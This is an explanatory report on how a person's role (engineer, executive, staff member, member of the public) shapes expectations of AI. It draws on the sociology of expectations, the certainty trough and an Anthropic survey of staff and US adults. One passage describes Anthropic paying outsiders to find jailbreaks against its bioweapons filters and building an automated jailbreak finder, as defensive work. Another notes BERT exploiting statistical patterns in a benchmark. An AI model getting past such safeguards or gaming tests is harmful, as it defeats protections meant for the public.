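# How role-driven expectations distort estimates of AI capabilities and risk

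## What technological expectations are and what they do

In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own staff mostly the same questions. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI expectations gap* that 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

The sociology of expectations studies how people form beliefs about a technology's future and what happens once they voice them. An expectation is a belief or statement about what a technology will be able to do, when, and with what effects. A founder's pitch contains expectations, and so does a neighbour's hunch about her job. A role is a person's position in relation to the technology, such as engineer, executive, funder, official, journalist or member of the public. Roles matter a good deal in AI because the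 people who know most about a system usually also have money or a career that depends on it, so their expectations are well informed but may be biased.

### From looking into the future to looking at it

The sociology of expectations grew out of science and technology studies, which examines how people produce scientific knowledge and technical objects. An early landmark was Harro van Lente's *Promising technology* (1993), a doctoral thesis at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. Its central claim was that people turn promises about a technology into requirements, a process now called the promise-requirement cycle. In 2002, scholars from sociology, economics and innovation studies set up the Expectations Network, whose stated interests included how expectations differ between policy makers, research scientists and consumers. Borup and Konrad (2004) wrote *Expectations in nanotechnology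 and in energy* as a background paper for a workshop at Risø in Denmark. The field's name was settled by the time Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) published *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, an editorial in a double issue of the journal *Technology Analysis and Strategic Management*.

These researchers studied how people use ideas about the future in the present, whereas forecasters try to predict what will happen. The essay collection *Contested Futures* proposed this approach. Brown and Michael (2003) took it up in *A Sociology of Expectations*, asking how people invoke the future "to marshal resources, coordinate activities and manage uncertainty".

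Brown and Michael studied expectations about xenotransplantation, transplanting animal organs and tissues into humans. They gathered documents going back two decades or more, interviewed researchers, surgeons and policy people, and ran focus groups with members of the public, encouraging them to reflect on how expectations had changed. They distinguished two habits in the answers. People recall how they or others once pictured the future ("retrospecting prospects"), and they use those memories to argue about current expectations ("prospecting retrospects"). People who doubt today's claims about AI because earlier waves of AI disappointed are doing the second.

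An account of how a claim influenced investors does not establish whether the claim was true, and for AI both its influence and its truth matter.

### How a statement about the future changes it

A statement about the future is performative when it changes that future by redirecting money or people or altering rules. The word comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who applied it to utterances such as "I promise", which do something rather than describe something. Brown (2003), in *Hope Against Hype*, argues that people circulate visions of a technology to produce this effect.

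When a developer announces that a capability is five years away, an investor may believe it and put in money, students may choose the subject, a rival may start its own programme for fear of falling behind, and an official may begin drafting rules. These responses may make the capability arrive sooner or in a different form, even if the developer had no good grounds for the estimate.

Van Lente later divided the effects of expectations into legitimacy, direction and coordination. Pollock and Williams repeat this scheme in *After Hype*, which draws on long fieldwork among the firms that assess digital technologies. Legitimacy gives a project a protected space, where its promoters face fewer challenges while they have little to show. Direction makes some technical paths look plausible, so researchers with many options know where to start. Coordination means that participants take on complementary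 roles. For example, a supplier will build a component for a product that does not exist yet if it expects others to build the rest. One of Pollock and Williams's examples is graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick. When the 2010 Nobel Prize in Physics went to work on the material, the award revived interest, brought in funding and made promised applications more credible. Government initiatives and industry roadmaps followed.

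A performative expectation can change what people do without coming true. British research on xenotransplantation had permission for some of the most severe animal experiments that UK law allowed, and Brown describes how very optimistic expectations of benefit helped to justify them. The Swiss drug company Novartis funded the work through a British firm, Imutran. Results in animals stayed poor, and Novartis withdrew the money almost overnight, just as reports leaked that negative findings had been concealed. The promise had attracted funding and helped to win permissions, but the limitless supply of organs did not come. The people who make a promise also do not necessarily bear the losses when it fails. Many Icelanders bought shares in the genetics company deCODE after their government had promoted it, and the shares later fell to less than a tenth of their original value.

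Negative predictions about a technology can also affect what happens to it. Calling a technology overhyped may scare off the investment it needed to succeed, an effect that Pollock and Williams think researchers have hardly explored. Similarly, if someone warns that an AI system will cause harm and its developer responds by adding safeguards that work, the harm never occurs and the warning looks like a false alarm. This makes predictions of risk harder to score.

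Critics of the performativity thesis object that it does not explain why some expectations come true while others fade. They are also right that a researcher who studies only the announcement, and assumes that the rest followed, has in effect adopted the promoter's own story. Pollock and Williams answer by limiting the thesis to certain stages. In exploratory science there is no product to test, and a bold claim can help to create a field. Once customers are comparing products, they push back quickly, and promoters have to keep revising their claims. Frontier AI does not fit neatly into this scheme, since its developers sell products to very large numbers of people while also raising money for systems that do not exist.

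### Project, field and society

Pollock and Williams follow the innovation scholars Ruef and Markard in dividing expectations into those about a particular project, a whole technical field, and the technology's place in society. Expectations about a project fluctuate easily. Those about a field last longer, and those about society tend to last longest.

In AI, a project-level expectation might be that one company's next model will pass a certain exam. At the level of the field, many people expect language models to keep improving as developers spend more on computing. A societal expectation, older than any current product, is that thinking machines will one day transform human work. A weak model release can end the expectation about the exam without changing the one about work. Some apparent disagreements about AI probably arise because one person is talking about a particular product and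 another about changes over a century.

Bakker and Budde (2012), in *Technological hype and disappointment*, add a distinction between enactors, who develop or promote a technology, and selectors, who choose whether to support or adopt it. They studied the enthusiasm for hydrogen and fuel cells, which led rivals to compete both to innovate and to promise more than each other. The disappointment that followed did most damage where nobody had turned high expectations into stable institutions and long-term commitments.

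Enactor and selector are positions, and one organisation can hold both. An AI company acts as an enactor when it raises money and as a selector when it decides whose chips to rely on. Specialist journalists, consultants and analysts also shape expectations without quite fitting either position. They spend much of their working time on stories about innovations that they neither build nor buy.

### What hype is, and how it differs from a bubble

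In everyday speech, and often in scholarship, "hype" means exaggeration. Brown thinks that early promises are almost bound to be exaggerated, because a modest promise would not attract allies and investors in a crowded field. Businesses use the word differently, in the term "hype cycle", which refers to a standard curve of rising and falling expectations. Van Lente, Spitters and Peine note in *Comparing technological hype cycles* that consultancies sell models of this cycle to help clients decide when to invest.

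In this report, hype means a collective rise in expectations that attracts attention and resources, whether or not the expectations prove true. This definition is more useful for AI than one that presupposes error. If hype had to be false, nobody could identify it until the outcome was known, and calling AI hyped would mean deciding in advance that people expect too much of it. Pollock and Williams likewise recommend that researchers use the same tools to explain expectations that come true and those that fail. Counter-hype is the corresponding wave of claims that a technology has stalled or that its promoters have oversold it, and these claims can also be right or exaggerated.

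The attention a technology gets is a poor guide to its importance. In the 1980s, industrial robots dominated public discussion of automation, partly because they were visually striking. Programmable logic controllers, the plain electronic boxes that run factory machinery, went almost unnoticed, though they arguably had the greater effect.

The choice of cases in this literature is also somewhat suspect. Xenotransplantation, gene therapy and hydrogen cars became standard examples because they disappointed, or at least did so for a long time. They illustrate how hype can fail, but they cannot be used to estimate how often high expectations turn out to be correct or too low, because nobody chose them as a representative sample of technologies.

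A speculative bubble is narrower than hype. In a bubble, the price of an asset rises far above what the asset is worth because buyers expect to resell it for more, and then the price collapses. The economic historians Kindleberger and Aliber put the rise at 15 to 40 months. Hype can occur without a market price or a crash. It may fade slowly, move to another technology, or settle into routine use as evidence arrives. Pollock and Williams hold that every bubble involves hype but that much hype never produces a bubble. Shares in AI companies could therefore fall by half while AI systems kept improving, and the fall would be weak evidence of what the systems can do.

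### Four ways in which role affects an estimate

A role can affect an estimate through the information it provides, the people it attracts, the rewards it attaches to a claim, and the audience that people in the role address. This four-part division is the report's own, although researchers in the field have described something like each part.

Brown describes a "knowledge economy" of expectations, in which some groups have much better access to the facts than others. One British regulator recalled that xenotransplantation had seemed "just around the corner" when seen from a distance. Distance affects both what people expect and how sure they are, a pattern that the sociologist Donald MacKenzie called the certainty trough. In Anthropic's survey, the US adults and the company's staff had similar views of what AI could already do, but they differed in what they had got out of it. Among US adults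 who use AI at work, 26% said that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of staff. Yet in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues think this suggests that the groups differ in their experience of AI rather than in their theories of the labour market.

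The same figures might instead reflect the kinds of people each role attracts. People who expect little from AI have little reason to apply to an AI company, so employees may have formed their beliefs before they took the job. A group's make-up can shift its average view even when all its members see the same evidence. Pew Research Center (2025), which surveyed AI experts and the US public in 2024, found that experts were far more positive about AI than the public, but also that male experts were more optimistic than female experts. A panel with a different balance of men and women would therefore have given a different "expert view". A single survey cannot separate what people learned in a role from what they believed before they took it. Researchers would have to survey the same people before and after they changed jobs to do that.

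Information and attraction shape what a person privately believes will happen. Rewards and audience affect what that person says in public, and can make it differ from what they believe.

Rewards distort estimates most visibly when a promoter needs money. In van Lente's account of how expectations collapse, advocates of a troubled technology promote it harder as their doubts grow, because admitting the problems would lose them support. Eventually they can't keep up the effort, and the expectations collapse all at once. But rewards do not always favour higher estimates. A company that fears regulation may prefer to play down what its models can do, and a commentator can build a following by being sceptical. A campaigner against AI, like someone selling it, may gain from a high estimate of its powers.

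The audience affects what people claim about a technology even when the reward stays the same. Pollock and Williams followed Juvo, a start-up that at first emphasised the disruptive potential of its technology, then gradually shifted to customers and readiness for the market as analysts and investors helped reshape its story. They also describe advisers who coach technology firms towards restraint. These advisers tell firms to avoid phrases such as "game changer" and "we have no competitors", because experienced analysts take them as a sign that there is little behind the pitch.

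Beliefs about AI are hard to observe because researchers mostly have only statements to work with. Even a survey answer is a statement to someone, and Anthropic's staff were answering their employer. People may also come to believe what they have said often enough. Still, the distinction between belief and statement affects how outsiders should respond to insiders' claims. They should move their own estimates towards the insiders' if insiders expect more of AI because they have seen more, but discount what they hear if insiders say more because it benefits them.

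### Terms for reading forecasts

Telling these cases apart requires forecasts that are precise enough to check. A probabilistic forecast states how likely an outcome is, such as a 70% chance that an AI system will pass a named test by a named date. The median of a group's answers is the middle one when they are ranked, so a few extreme answers barely change it. When Sacher and colleagues fed each person's answers into an economic model, the median growth rate of the US economy in 2030 was 5.4% for the adults and 17.1% for the staff. The median doesn't show how widely a group's answers are spread, and two groups with different medians may overlap a good deal. Forecasters are calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Judging this takes many forecasts, because one miss at 70% means very little. Calibrated forecasts can still be unhelpful. If it rains on three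 days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or software bugs to fix, with a rule for scoring them. Benchmarks measure capability, or what AI systems can do when tested. Diffusion, meaning how far their use has spread and changed the economy, is measured with other data, such as sales, working hours and output, and a forecaster can be right about capability but years off on diffusion.

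## How distance from the work affects certainty

*Inventing Accuracy* (MacKenzie, 1990) describes how trust in American nuclear missiles did not simply increase with closeness to the work. The book draws on 140 interviews with guidance and navigation engineers, air force and navy officers, and defence officials, including the former defence secretaries Robert McNamara and James Schlesinger. Over the period it covers, the missiles went from moderately accurate weapons for attacking cities to highly accurate ones for attacking the other side's forces. Much of nuclear strategy therefore came to depend on how close to its target a missile would land in a war, which nobody could test directly without starting one.

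### The curve

MacKenzie grouped people by their distance from the work that produced the missile accuracy figures. The engineers who designed and tested the guidance systems were closest. They had considerable doubts, because anyone who has produced a measurement knows how many judgements went into it. Programme managers and the officers who would use the missiles were further away. They had the fewest doubts, because they were committed to the programme and saw the accuracy figures without the judgements behind them. People with no stake in the programme, or with a stake in a rival such as the manned bomber, were furthest away, and their doubts were also high.

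Some outsiders' doubts about missiles were technical, though outsiders often object to a technology on moral, economic or political grounds. An article in The New York Review of Books described one such doubt, called "the bias factor". Bias is the distance between the centre of a cluster of missile landings and the centre of the target, so missiles can land very consistently and still miss. The test results were highly classified and the article relied on interviews with scientists and former officials, so at least some outsiders had probably got their doubts from insiders.

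A graph of this pattern plots uncertainty against distance from the production of knowledge. The curve starts high with the producers, drops to its lowest point among managers and users, and rises again among outsiders. The name "certainty trough" is slightly confusing, because the dip is in uncertainty and the people at the bottom are the most certain. MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, wrote that several pieces of research suggested this shape, but he presented the curve as schematic, with no units on either axis. The horizontal axis also mixes distance with loyalty. A bomber engineer might understand missile guidance better than a missile programme's manager did, but the curve would still put the engineer further out.

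Managers in the middle may sound confident because they don't know what the engineers know, or because they know it and have reasons not to mention it. Lin (2026) includes both kinds of cause in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*. Some are psychological, such as the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. Others are organisational, including "strategic misrepresentation" by programme managers who want resources. To the extent that managers deliberately misrepresent things, the bottom of the trough describes their public statements, and they could privately be as doubtful as the engineers.

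### Promised organs and remembered promises

Brown and Michael applied the trough to expectations, where people are unsure what a technology will do in future as well as how well it works now. Their interviews about xenotransplantation show how confident people were early on. In the early 1990s, a leading British xenotransplantation company expected to run clinical trials in 1996. Researchers had learned to give animal tissue some of the genetic markers of the human immune system. Many people thought that once this overcame hyperacute rejection, the immune system's immediate attack on a foreign organ, the rest would be easy. Other immune barriers then appeared. One researcher remembered heart surgeons talking as if everyone would get a pig heart at fifty. The optimism also affected regulation. A regulator explained that his committee included a transplant surgeon but no neurologists because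 it dealt with whole organs, although animal cells might also have had uses in the brain.

The interviewees largely agreed about this history but disagreed about what it implied for stem cells, the next promising field. A kidney surgeon who had worked on xenotransplantation expected stem-cell research to move quickly. He said that putting a pig kidney into a person went against basic biology, and he did not expect the same level of obstacles with stem cells. A researcher at the Roslin Institute, which had cloned Dolly the sheep, thought stem cells would hit the "same brick walls" and that the need for money was pushing people to hype them. Brown and Michael interpret the difference as an effect of distance from primary research in biotechnology. In their view, people close to the research expected the next field to disappoint as the last one had, while people further away treated the new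 field as an exception.

This is suggestive, but it rests on a handful of extracts, which they call a "small fieldwork snapshot". The surgeon is also an awkward example, because being close to one disappointment did not make him cautious about the next field. If the trough explains his optimism, then closeness to the particular field is what matters, and experience of a neighbouring one may not carry over.

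Brown and Michael also added change over time to the theory, since MacKenzie's curve shows a single moment. In the early years of xenotransplantation, the trough was wide and many people shared the confidence, but it narrowed to cover only a few as the problems became apparent. Brown and Michael also allowed one person to occupy two positions. A scientist who is cautious in the laboratory may make strong claims to investors, using her own results as a manager would, without feeling any contradiction.

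Brown and Michael finally related uncertainty to the age of a field. People often judge a field to be young because its promoters promise so much, and then explain the promises by its youth. To avoid this circular reasoning, Brown and Michael measured newness on a diagram with two axes, one running from established to new activities and the other from established to new networks of people and organisations. Where both are new, as with xenotransplantation and stem cells, researchers are very uncertain in private and talk most about revolutions and breakthroughs in public. Where both are established, people have fewer doubts and put their effort into the planning and administration that protect what they have. A technology can occupy several positions on the diagram at once. Treating patients with animal organs would have required new practices and new organisations, but immunologists took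 up some of the techniques in existing laboratories.

If this is right, loud promises are weak evidence that the people making them are sure, and the promises may be loudest where the researchers themselves have the most doubts.

### Modellers who trusted their models

The certainty trough assumes that the people who produce knowledge are the best judges of it. In 2005 the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen challenged this assumption after observing and interviewing climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists they dealt with. The modellers worked on general circulation models, the computer simulations used to project how greenhouse gas emissions will change the climate. Lahsen found that the modellers were sometimes less able than users to identify the models' shortcomings.

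Meteorologists at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research who wanted a chance to validate the models complained that the modellers had a "fortress mentality". *Truth Machines* (2006), a post on Climate Audit, a blog critical of climate models, reproduces this passage from her paper, along with one about modellers who joked that they would like a "dream button" for blowing up a satellite when its data did not support their results. The joke is ambiguous, since the modellers who made it presumably knew that the data were a problem. Isaac Held, a climate modeller, replied under the post that some of his colleagues oversold their research, others were too critical of it, and most spent the bulk of their time comparing models with observations. The climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe expressed something close to MacKenzie's view in The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind the climate hype*: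 "The more you know about models, the less you trust them".

In a comment on the blog Inkstain, Lahsen agreed that climate modellers as a whole were well aware of the pitfalls. She added that people who use any kind of model or theory can fail to be consistently sceptical of it.

Her objection to the horizontal axis is harder to answer. Researchers build a climate model at several sites, and its producers are difficult to separate from its users. An oceanographer, for example, might know the ocean part of a model thoroughly but take its treatment of clouds on trust. Such a person is close to one part of the model and far from another, so there is no single distance to plot.

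The certainty a scientist expresses can also depend on the audience. *Wrong, but Useful* (Christley, Mort and colleagues, 2013) examined how scientists and officials talked about models of livestock disease, especially those of Britain's 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic. One scientific paper reported that a model could in many cases predict exactly which farms would become infected. The following year, a report reviewing a government department's use of models warned that results for individual farms were too uncertain to be of much use. One scientist was an author of both, so that scientist's position on MacKenzie's vertical axis depends on which document is used.

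The theory is partly right despite these objections, but distance is probably the wrong variable. The people who doubted the climate models included some modellers, as well as meteorologists who knew the observations well. Both groups had ways to find out that a model was wrong, unlike an official who reads only the final projection. Doubt probably depends on how often people see a technology fail. People who work closely with it often do, but a researcher who rarely checks a model against anything outside it may not, and a user who checks it every day will.

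### Researchers, managers and users of AI

*Donald MacKenzie's Inventing Accuracy and the Science Wars* (Chaudhury, 2019) suggests that MacKenzie's ideas about accuracy and testing might apply to AI. The parallel is fairly close, because a researcher who runs a benchmark knows how the score changes with the wording of the instructions or the choice of tasks, whereas an investor sees only the score. MacKenzie's certainty trough therefore implies that AI researchers will be unsure what their systems can do, managers and investors will be sure, and outsiders, such as researchers committed to other methods, will be doubtful.

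Interviews mostly support the prediction about researchers. For *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) interviewed 25 specialists who were developing AI in the UK between 2017 and 2019. They could not agree on what AI was or whether it could be defined. They said that hype might harm their research by leading people to expect or fear more than researchers could deliver. Yet many admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to convince investors and secure funds. These researchers were reporting in themselves the switch between researcher and entrepreneur that Brown and Michael described. The interviews ended before ChatGPT and later systems, so they are evidence that these specialists were cautious, but not that their caution was or wasn't justified.

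The outsiders in Galanos's account fit the theory less well. He found that influential public figures with no technical expertise in AI had shaped the public debate, presenting AI either as the solution to many problems or as the end of humanity. Outsiders doubted that nuclear missiles would work as advertised, whereas someone who thinks AI will end humanity has little doubt about its power but doubts that it will do good. "Doubtful outsiders" could therefore mean people who think AI is weak or people who think it is dangerous, and these groups disagree about what it will be able to do.

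In *Beyond the hype*, De Togni, Erikainen and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 people who developed or used AI and robots in health and social care: 18 scientists, four clinicians, and eight people from industry and care organisations, including chief executives of IT companies. The elite scientists were slightly more pessimistic than the others. One senior scientist who had spent a whole career studying robots that assist people socially did not fully trust them and advised paying human carers more instead. Many interviewees stressed realism but also contributed to the hype, since promises attract investment in their work. De Togni and colleagues argue that ambiguity helped these professionals justify their work and shield it from criticism.

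This supports the trough only weakly. The researchers classed people as elite based on their publications and media contributions, not their closeness to the technology. Pessimism is also different from uncertainty, since a scientist can be pessimistic and still be sure that robots will never replace nurses. The team did not interview caregivers or patients, so the results cannot show whether doubt rises again among people further from the technology.

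The clearest evidence about managers comes from a comparison of the expectations of managers, users and technologists in ten customised AI projects at eight Italian firms. Successive waves of hype had inflated the managers' expectations, which often clashed with users' concerns and with what the organisations were ready to do. These clashes made it harder to complete the projects and get tangible results, but shared visions of AI kept the projects moving. This is evidence about diffusion more than capability, because a project can fail at an unprepared firm even if the AI system does what its developer promised.

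The managers' confidence fits MacKenzie's theory. But he placed users in the certainty trough with managers, and the users in the Italian firms had concerns. Grouping them made sense for nuclear missiles, because no officer ever fired one in war and saw where it landed. An employee who works with an AI system every day sees its mistakes, much as the meteorologists saw the errors of climate models. For AI, it is therefore better to separate the people who buy or commission a system from the people who work with it.

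### Confident insiders

The staff of AI companies are the hardest case for the theory. Many of them do the research themselves, but the great majority of the staff in Anthropic's survey expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The survey shows how many people expected this, not how sure each of them was. If every employee put the chance at 60%, they might all say they expected it and still have serious doubts. AI companies also employ lawyers and salespeople, whom MacKenzie would place with the managers.

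People can also be unsure about one thing and confident about another. The missile engineers doubted particular figures for particular weapons. An AI researcher may have little idea whether the next model will pass a certain test, but be confident that models will keep improving because she has watched them improve for years. Xenotransplantation researchers saw their experiments hit one barrier after another. If doubt depends on how often people see a technology fail, both their caution and AI researchers' confidence could be reasonable responses to experience.

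Lahsen's work suggests a less flattering explanation, that people who spend years building a system become worse at seeing its flaws. AI company staff are especially exposed to this because many of them build the models, use them all day, own shares in the company and have few outside colleagues to contradict them. Interviewers cannot easily tell this blindness from well-founded confidence, because both sound the same. Repeated forecasting surveys are better suited to this, because researchers can check whether the most certain people were right once the forecast dates have passed. One such survey is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which covers experts, members of the US public and superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments.

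## How AI engineers and executives form and state expectations

People who build AI are expected to meet their own predictions. An engineer who tells her managers that a model will draft reliable contracts by spring will probably spend the winter trying to make that true, and once the chief executive has repeated the prediction to customers, the engineer can't easily withdraw it. Harro van Lente uses the term "promise-requirement cycle" for the process by which a prediction becomes an obligation for the people who made it.

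### From promise to requirement

The cycle begins when researchers see an opportunity and make a promise about it to people who control money or permission. If those people accept the promise, they give the researchers funds and some time to work without showing much, and they start to expect something in return. The researchers then turn the broad promise into specifications, each a task they can fail at. When results arrive, the backers compare them with the promise. The researchers explain any shortfall and make a further promise, often a corrected version of the first, and the cycle starts again.

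Van Lente and Arie Rip, another Dutch scholar of science and technology, studied a case in *The Rise of Membrane Technology* (1998). A membrane is a thin layer that lets some substances through and holds others back. Membranes have separate uses, such as desalting water and cleaning the blood of kidney patients, but promoters began to speak of "membrane technology" as one field with a great future. At first the field existed mainly in what people said about it. Once others organised research around the label, a chemist looking for support had good reason to present her work as membrane technology, and her backers had grounds to ask what membranes had delivered. For instance, a funder who has accepted that membranes will clean waste water cheaply can ask how much water a square metre lets through in an hour and how soon it clogs. This can happen without anyone lying, and the promise may be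 sound.

Anthropic runs bounties that pay outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting an AI model past its safeguards. Hundreds of people have taken part. On 19 February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company promised to develop an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all those people combined. The promise covered the filters that stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and said it had "moderate confidence" of meeting it. It built an automated system and compared it with bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September. It recorded the goal as complete on 6 October and removed it from the roadmap on 19 October.

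Anthropic promised this in cautious terms and delivered almost three months early, so it never had to revise the goal. But it wrote the requirement, chose the test and judged the result itself, whereas in van Lente's account researchers answer to whoever accepted their promise.

Self-driving cars are a better example of revision. In 2015 Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, called self-driving almost a solved problem. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) recounts that he kept promoting Tesla's system while repeatedly having to retract or qualify his claims. His 2015 claim specified no distance or accident rate, so no single result could show it was wrong. Vague promises like this attract support without quite becoming requirements. The long delay also misled sceptics. Thais wrote in 2024 that safe and reliable driverless cars were still not coming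 soon, although Waymo, a sister company of Google, was already carrying paying passengers in driverless taxis in Phoenix and San Francisco.

### What Anthropic's staff and the public expect

Public promises come from the few people who speak for a company. Anthropic's survey of August 2026 shows what many more of its employees expected. In an internal poll, 1,334 staff from every department gave answers, which the researchers did not weight. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed US adults through an opt-in online panel and weighted their answers to match the US population. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary by Park (2026), describes the method in detail.

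Both groups saw eight tasks, ranging from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. They said when AI would be able to do each one as well as a skilled expert, regardless of whether anyone would actually use it for that. Other questions dealt with adoption, how independently AI would work, the time it would save, and whether people who lost their jobs would find new ones. These are the main results that Sacher and colleagues report:

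| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own work they expect AI to be able to do by 2030 | 28% (those with jobs) | 75% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% (those with jobs) | over half |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% (those who use AI at work) | 59% |
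| Median growth of the US economy in 2030 implied by their answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The growth rates come from the researchers' economic model and are not anyone's own forecast. An economy growing at 17.1% a year would double in about four and a half years, compared with about 13 years at 5.4%. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the difference between the two groups.

The public figures exclude adults who chose "don't know", who made up 12% to 21% of respondents depending on the question. Including them would reduce the share who expected a Nobel-level discovery from 39% to roughly 31–34%. The staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. When Morning Consult repeated the public survey with 7,613 adults in September, the share expecting such a discovery rose from 39% to 44%, while the implied growth rate barely moved.

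### Experience, selection and financial interest

Sacher and colleagues attribute the gap to experience of AI, because both groups linked automation of their own work to higher unemployment in much the same way. This is fairly good evidence that the two groups share a theory of the labour market.

But this doesn't show that experience explains the gap. If Anthropic's staff already expected a great deal of AI when they were hired, or if owning shares had raised their estimates, they would also give higher figures for what AI will do, and the link between automation and unemployment could still be the same as among the public. The similar link therefore counts against one explanation of the gap, but it doesn't favour experience over selection or financial interest.

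*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that the staff's experience is unusual. By August, AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, were working six hours interactively for every hour that an employee worked. Tracking the same employees over time showed that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools, which makes it less likely that AI use and output were linked only because the best workers used AI most. Employees also saw that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would have taken half the working week.

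Most Americans have not had this experience. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 US adults in the summer of 2026 and found that 55% of workers did not use AI regularly. Only 9% of workers said that AI saved them eight or more hours a week, and they accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. But use was spreading quickly. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August.

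The heaviest users among the public would make a useful comparison group, because they have a lot of experience with AI but most of them presumably neither work for an AI company nor own shares in one. If they answered Anthropic's questions much as its staff did, that would support Sacher and colleagues' explanation. If they answered like the rest of the public, selection or financial interest would look more important. The test would be imperfect, because people who expect a lot from AI probably start using it sooner.

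Selection is likely to be strong at Anthropic in particular. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company built around the fear that AI could end humanity. Many of the staff probably expected rapid progress before they saw any of the company's internal systems.

They also had a growing financial interest in high expectations, because employees with shares gain when investors expect AI to transform the economy. On 10 November 2026, less than four weeks after the survey came out, Anthropic's *Announcements* page reported the start of a roadshow, a series of meetings to present the company's share offering to investors. By the end of the month, Anthropic was a public company worth $1 trillion.

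However, the answers do not look much like salesmanship. Staff trying to promote their products would have reason to exaggerate what AI can do now and to deny that automation causes unemployment. But they largely agreed with the public about current abilities, and they linked automation to unemployment as readily as everyone else. This is only modest evidence of candour, since customers can check claims about present abilities but nobody can yet check claims about 2030.

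Anthropic was also surveying its own staff. An employee who thought progress was slowing might have hesitated to tell her employer. The company itself decided what to ask and when to publish. Sacher and colleagues say the staff's answers are not the company's plans or official forecasts. This caveat helps readers interpret the figures, but it doesn't remove the pressure on the employees who answered.

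The answers about time saved need particular caution because the growth figures depend heavily on them. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used Claude to estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken without it. Claude put the average at about 90 minutes and the saving at about 80%. The method left out the time people spent checking and correcting the work. Randomised trials comparing people with and without AI had typically found smaller savings, including 56%, 26% and 14%, and some had found a loss of time. Those trials often used older models, so they may understate the savings staff were experiencing in 2026. But people who judge by the speed of a first draft are likely to overestimate the saving, whether or not they work for Anthropic.

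Experience probably explains much of the gap, because the two groups use AI so differently, but the survey can't show how much.

### What insiders know that outsiders do not

Employees of AI companies have experience that outsiders cannot get, because the companies test and use models before releasing them and may keep some for internal use. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their most capable internal models could be released safely. Whether or not their fear was justified, they were judging systems that the public had never used. An outsider who bases a forecast on the best model on sale is working from an earlier stage of AI development.

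Insiders can also run models for longer. Parekh compares a 36-hour research run inside a lab, which used about 31 million tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes), with the roughly 3 million tokens a customer on a $200-a-month plan could use in the same time. At list prices, the lab's run would cost about $1,250, so a well-funded outsider could buy some of the insiders' advantage.

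The computing used to train a model is harder to observe. Outside researchers estimate it from whatever clues companies provide, and people use the estimates to work out why models are improving. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms for training and running models.

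This affects forecasts as well as the historical record. An outsider who thinks a new model needed ten times the computing of the last one may expect progress to slow as chips, electricity and money run short. An insider who knows the company used far less can expect progress to continue for longer on the same budget. In this example, the outsider underestimates future progress because she overestimated the resources behind past progress. Better algorithms might also become harder to find, though. And Kaplan was an executive describing figures that outsiders mostly can't check, so his statement corrects their estimates only as far as they trust him.

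The science writer Philip Ball argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable judges of AI. But insiders also see more of the technology, so they could have both better information and worse judgement. Which matters more will depend on the subject. An Anthropic employee who has used an unreleased model for three months is well placed to say what customers will be able to do with AI next year, but she has no such advantage in predicting how soon hospitals will reorganise their work around it. Her workplace may even mislead her, because Anthropic has adopted AI far more thoroughly than most employers.

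The 17.1% growth figure depends on what AI will be able to do, about which the staff have private information, and on adoption and re-employment across the economy, about which they have little. Outsiders therefore have reason to move towards the staff's view of capability without accepting their implied view of growth.

### How researchers overstate their results

Private information also makes it easier for researchers to exaggerate, since few people can contradict them. Thais, of Columbia University, blames researchers for much of the AI hype that other writers attribute to the press and investors. She defines hype as claims that neither rigorous experiments nor theory support, so her use of the word is always a criticism.

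One of her main criticisms is of benchmarks. The language model BERT scored well on a test of whether it could follow arguments, but later research showed that it had exploited accidental statistical patterns in the questions, so it was wrong to describe its performance as reasoning. Similarly, a system that detects disease in one hospital's scans may fail on scans from another. Researchers often give a system's accuracy without saying how uncertain the figure is, so readers have no warning of such failures.

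Researchers' choice of words can also distort estimates of what AI can do. Researchers at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind called a game-playing system "superhuman" and said that it worked "without human knowledge", although people who understood the game had designed it. Thais thinks researchers sometimes use grand language partly because they don't fully understand why their systems work. Journalists then struggle to describe the systems more precisely than their makers do.

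Researchers whose funders expect quick returns have reason to exaggerate how new and fast their work is, and to say less about its safety and reliability. Thais borrows the term "novelty trap" for this position. Occasionally a company goes beyond exaggeration and cheats, as the Chinese technology company Baidu did on ImageNet, a widely used test of image recognition.

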